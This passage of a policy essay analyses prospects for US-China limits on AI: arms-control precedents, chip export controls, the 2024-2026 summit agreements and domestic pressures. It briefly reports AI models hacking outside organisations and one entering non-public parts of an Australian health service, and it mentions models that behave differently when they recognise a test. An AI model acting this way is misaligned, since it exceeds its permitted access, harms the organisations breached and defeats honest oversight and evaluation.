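The condition with the best record is that each side can check the other's compliance without revealing too much about itself. The superpowers could do this for every limit they largely kept, but not for the atomic controls proposed in 1946 or the ban on biological weapons. A shock seems neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement, since Hiroshima produced none and the treaties of 1972 followed no comparable crisis. Parity between rivals seems to matter more for limits on weapons that threaten one of them than for agreements on a shared environmental problem.

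The column on industry is the least reassuring for AI, because none of these cases shows that great powers would accept a limit that cost their leading companies a large part of their expected profits. The military treaties did not require private companies to give up a major civilian technology, and the CFC producers had substitutes to sell. Climate change may be a closer comparison on cost, because fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs. Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target for cutting emissions.

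Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and several tend to change together, as parity and satellites did between 1964 and 1972. Historians also judge the conditions after learning the outcome. They can easily call the exposure from the INF inspections tolerable because the two governments accepted them, although the governments' secrets were hardly less valuable in 1987 than in 1983. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by using records of what officials said at the time. The arms races they study account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

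The cases also leave out proposals that never reached serious negotiation, and most come from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those two countries had years to learn from failed talks. The INF negotiations lasted seven years with interruptions, and Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing ways to monitor a complete nuclear test ban. Daley recommends that AI laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists start similar tests now, in much shorter cycles, to find out what monitoring equipment can detect and what secrets it would reveal.

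## What the United States and China want and have accepted so far

Between 2024 and 2026, the leaders of the United States and China said that humans should control nuclear weapons and take part in other major military decisions, and that the two governments should be able to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Nothing the two countries have agreed to so far limits how fast or how far either develops AI, and none of it would need monitoring equipment.

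### Whether both states are racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues cite this conclusion and add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

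A claim can be true even if its promoters profit from it, so China's own plans matter more. In the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu says the United States concentrates its resources on ever stronger models, while China tries to spread AI through its factories, public services and computing networks. A January 2026 Chinese policy on AI in manufacturing fits this description.

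But Lu presents this as a different route to AGI, not as a lack of interest in it. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo also called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI. Some Chinese companies are more explicit about AGI, as Alibaba's spending plans show. In the same collection, Qi Haotian notes that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces.

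Chinese models have also improved quickly. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the best of them trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores in October, compared with about 15% earlier in the year. A small gap in scores can still take months to close, and fast progress reveals little about whether a country wants superintelligence or better products.

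Public evidence suggests that China wants to lead in AI and to match the United States militarily, but it does not support the common claim in Washington that the Chinese government has made it a national goal to reach superintelligence first. China could be hiding a programme to do so, since a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would use only about 1% of the chips it probably has.

China says it does not seek an AI arms race, and American commanders have signalled restraint, but Qi thinks neither side is willing to look weak. Qi argues that their rivalry is worse than a security dilemma, because each side wants to use AI to change the balance in its own favour. This argument counts against Katzke and Futerman's assumption that both states want only security.

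### Chip controls as something to trade

The United States has restricted chip sales to China, but less strictly than a government set on winning the AI race above all else would. The Biden administration banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with those rules. It reversed that decision in July and agreed in August to take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, for a 25% share. Rendall and colleagues cite such loosening as evidence that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

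On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new limits also cover chips that Chinese organisations can rent in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne.

Beijing complains that US export controls are meant to hold China back, so relaxing them is an obvious concession for Washington to offer in return for limits on AI. The two governments have already traded concessions on export controls. In late 2025, China suspended new restrictions on rare earths, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Neither government accepted a limit on AI as part of that exchange.

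A similar trade for AI restraint would be harder. China gained access to the H200 without limiting its AI development, so it may expect further concessions on the same terms. It has also ordered few H200s, so offering more would be a weak inducement. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". If he is right, better chips or chip-making equipment would still be valuable to Beijing.

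They would also be riskier for Washington to give up. In Gan's model, more compute for the follower leaves the leader less time to respond, so trading chips for a pause could make the pause harder to keep. Washington could reduce this risk by selling better chips only to data centres that inspectors could monitor. This would give China more computing power while letting the United States see how China used it.

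### What China has proposed

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and has since launched a World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. At the organisation's launch, Xi called for openness and said countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank.

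Those two aims can conflict. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, and no government can recall the copies. The Center for American Progress says some experts took Xi's remark about control as a hint that Beijing might restrict such releases if they caused security problems.

Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. The two sides would first have to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The United States would also have to show, through public rules and third-party audits, that it held its own companies to the same standards. The closest either government has come to proposing a limit on AI is a Chinese proposal, mentioned by the Center for American Progress, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious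 harm.

The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second condition. The administration has held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI under what amounts to a licensing system, while exempting downloadable Chinese models. But that assessment seems generous, because CCTV asked for public rules and the framework is secret. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI, but only from January 2028.

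The first condition may be harder to meet. Washington says it restricts chips for security reasons, while Beijing sees an attempt to hold back a competitor. Both governments could accept the distinction between protecting security and holding back a competitor, yet disagree about which of the two a policy does. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has also found that Chinese sources define "loss of control" in many ways.

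### What the leaders have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi met in Peru that November and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The sentence about nuclear weapons covers the decision to use them, but not the warnings and analysis that precede it. A president could personally order a nuclear strike because an AI system had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack. Sun Chenghao, a contributor to Xiao and colleagues, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and suggests examining each step of a nuclear decision for specific risks. Sun would also ask Russia, Britain and France to adopt the principle.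 Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders reached agreements on nuclear risks in November, which may make Russia easier to approach.

In 2025, after Trump returned to office, the two governments said at a meeting in Busan that they would continue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new official dialogue. Relations were tense. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had just accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

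The United States and China made two commitments on AI at their September summit in Washington. The White House described them as a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", due to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for all AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both commitments but called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue". CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

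An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous mistake. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If an American model accidentally broke into a Chinese military network, Chinese commanders might have only hours to decide whether it was an attack. A prompt warning from Washington could help if Beijing believed it.

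The governments have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would also depend on each side answering the other's calls. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

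Bessent described the third agreement in a television interview after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In one answer, he said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In another, he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign.

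Even the broader version may not require much. An officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets in ten minutes is involved in every decision but can't examine any properly. Pentagon policy has required appropriate human judgement over the use of force since 2012, so the United States gave up little. The agreement is still useful if it leads military officials to discuss what adequate human involvement would look like.

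### Whether the November dialogue took place

It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session due in November. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). On 10 November, he said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue.

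On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue only as scheduled for that month. By early December there was no public sign that a separate session had happened. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November round, or officials may have met without announcing it.

The known result is the understanding on military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not specify them.

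Chinese negotiators had wanted more detail. They said time had been short in September and that they planned to discuss specific problems in November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to CCTV. The topics it lists include shared definitions of serious AI risks and rules on what governments must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. It also calls for more countries to have a say. Bessent's agenda put more weight on testing models before release and keeping humans in command. Both lists include incidents, so the first detailed rules will probably cover those.

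Some American experts had lower expectations. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Kyle Chan suggested starting by sharing limited information about incidents, including material that was already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on containing powerful models and testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable framework because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

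### Pressure for and against restraint in the United States

Some of the strongest calls for restraint come from inside the AI industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories later passed 1,300, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter didn't say how the pacing should work.

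That month both companies disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. The companies paused training new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September and that Sam Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development. Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

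Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law requiring frontier AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The criticism has some merit for testing and risk assessments, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mainly delay companies like Anthropic.

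If Chinese companies kept working at the same speed, two such waits would shorten the American lead by four to six months. A government that adopted Amodei's plan would therefore soon have a reason to ask China to wait as well.

Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reason depends on what China would do, so Washington could test it by asking Beijing whether it would slow down under verification. The Center for American Progress wanted American negotiators to ask nearly the same question in September. The published results of the summit don't mention it.

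Trump has become less dismissive of AI risks without accepting limits on development. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Later that month, he agreed to the incident channel but was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead. By early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November, the day of his meeting with Xi, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

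Companies lobby for various policies, not only for faster AI development. American companies opposed restrictions on downloadable Chinese models, and the administration has not imposed any. Nvidia gains from selling chips to China, while Anthropic wants tighter controls on those sales. These companies might agree to resist an expensive treaty, but they would disagree about which concessions to offer Beijing.

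The American public is more worried about AI than the administration is. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. This makes it politically easier for a president to support restraint, but the question did not mention that slowing down might give China the lead or that a deal might require Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Support could fall once opponents of a particular deal raised those points.

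### Pressure for and against restraint in China

Chinese leaders have a selfish reason to want limits on AI. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The Center for American Progress suggests that the party worries most about an American company releasing an uncontrollable model under pressure from investors, because the party believes it can manage Chinese companies. This is an outsider's inference, but it would explain why Beijing wants detailed incident reports and audits of American developers.

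The same confidence could make China less willing to accept limits on itself. If Chinese leaders think the danger comes mainly from American companies, they may see little need for foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres. The military's plans for AI and the government's industrial plans also give powerful institutions a reason to want faster development. Beijing might therefore support strict rules on reporting accidents but refuse a cap on training.

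Chinese scientists and policy experts exert some pressure for restraint. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua says many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading. Such talks can develop ideas for officials to use later, but they do not show what Xi would accept. Chan says Beijing's recent approval of an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants permission to engage.

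Public opinion in China is harder to judge. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, and censorship limits criticism of national policy. There is no known Chinese counterpart to the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Chinese AI workers may be less worried than American ones, or may think signing such a letter would end their careers.

### Signs of movement towards binding limits

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Both governments could make a modest advance by publishing the same text, which would define a reportable incident, set a deadline for reporting it and name an office on each side. This would require them to agree on what counts as dangerous, though it would not slow AI development. The first real test would come when one government had to report an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies.

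Domestic law would be a stronger sign, because a government can't credibly promise a rival that its companies will stop unless it can stop them. The US Congress could give regulators the power to block a training run. China already requires companies to register many public AI services and assess their security, and it could go further by requiring permission to train models above a certain size or to release their weights.

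Preparations for verification would be better evidence that the two governments are serious about cooperating than another statement by their leaders. They could exchange counts of their AI chips, or each could let the other test a network tap at one data centre. They could also tie chip sales to monitoring. Any of these steps would cost money and expose some information, which a government is unlikely to accept if it only wants to appear cooperative.

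The clearest sign of restraint would be a numerical limit that forced a company in each country to cancel or delay something it had planned, with a review date and a way to check compliance. Signs of movement in the opposite direction could include Congress funding the AGI programme that its commission recommended in 2024, or China naming superintelligence as a national goal and starting to move chips from commercial companies into a closed state project.
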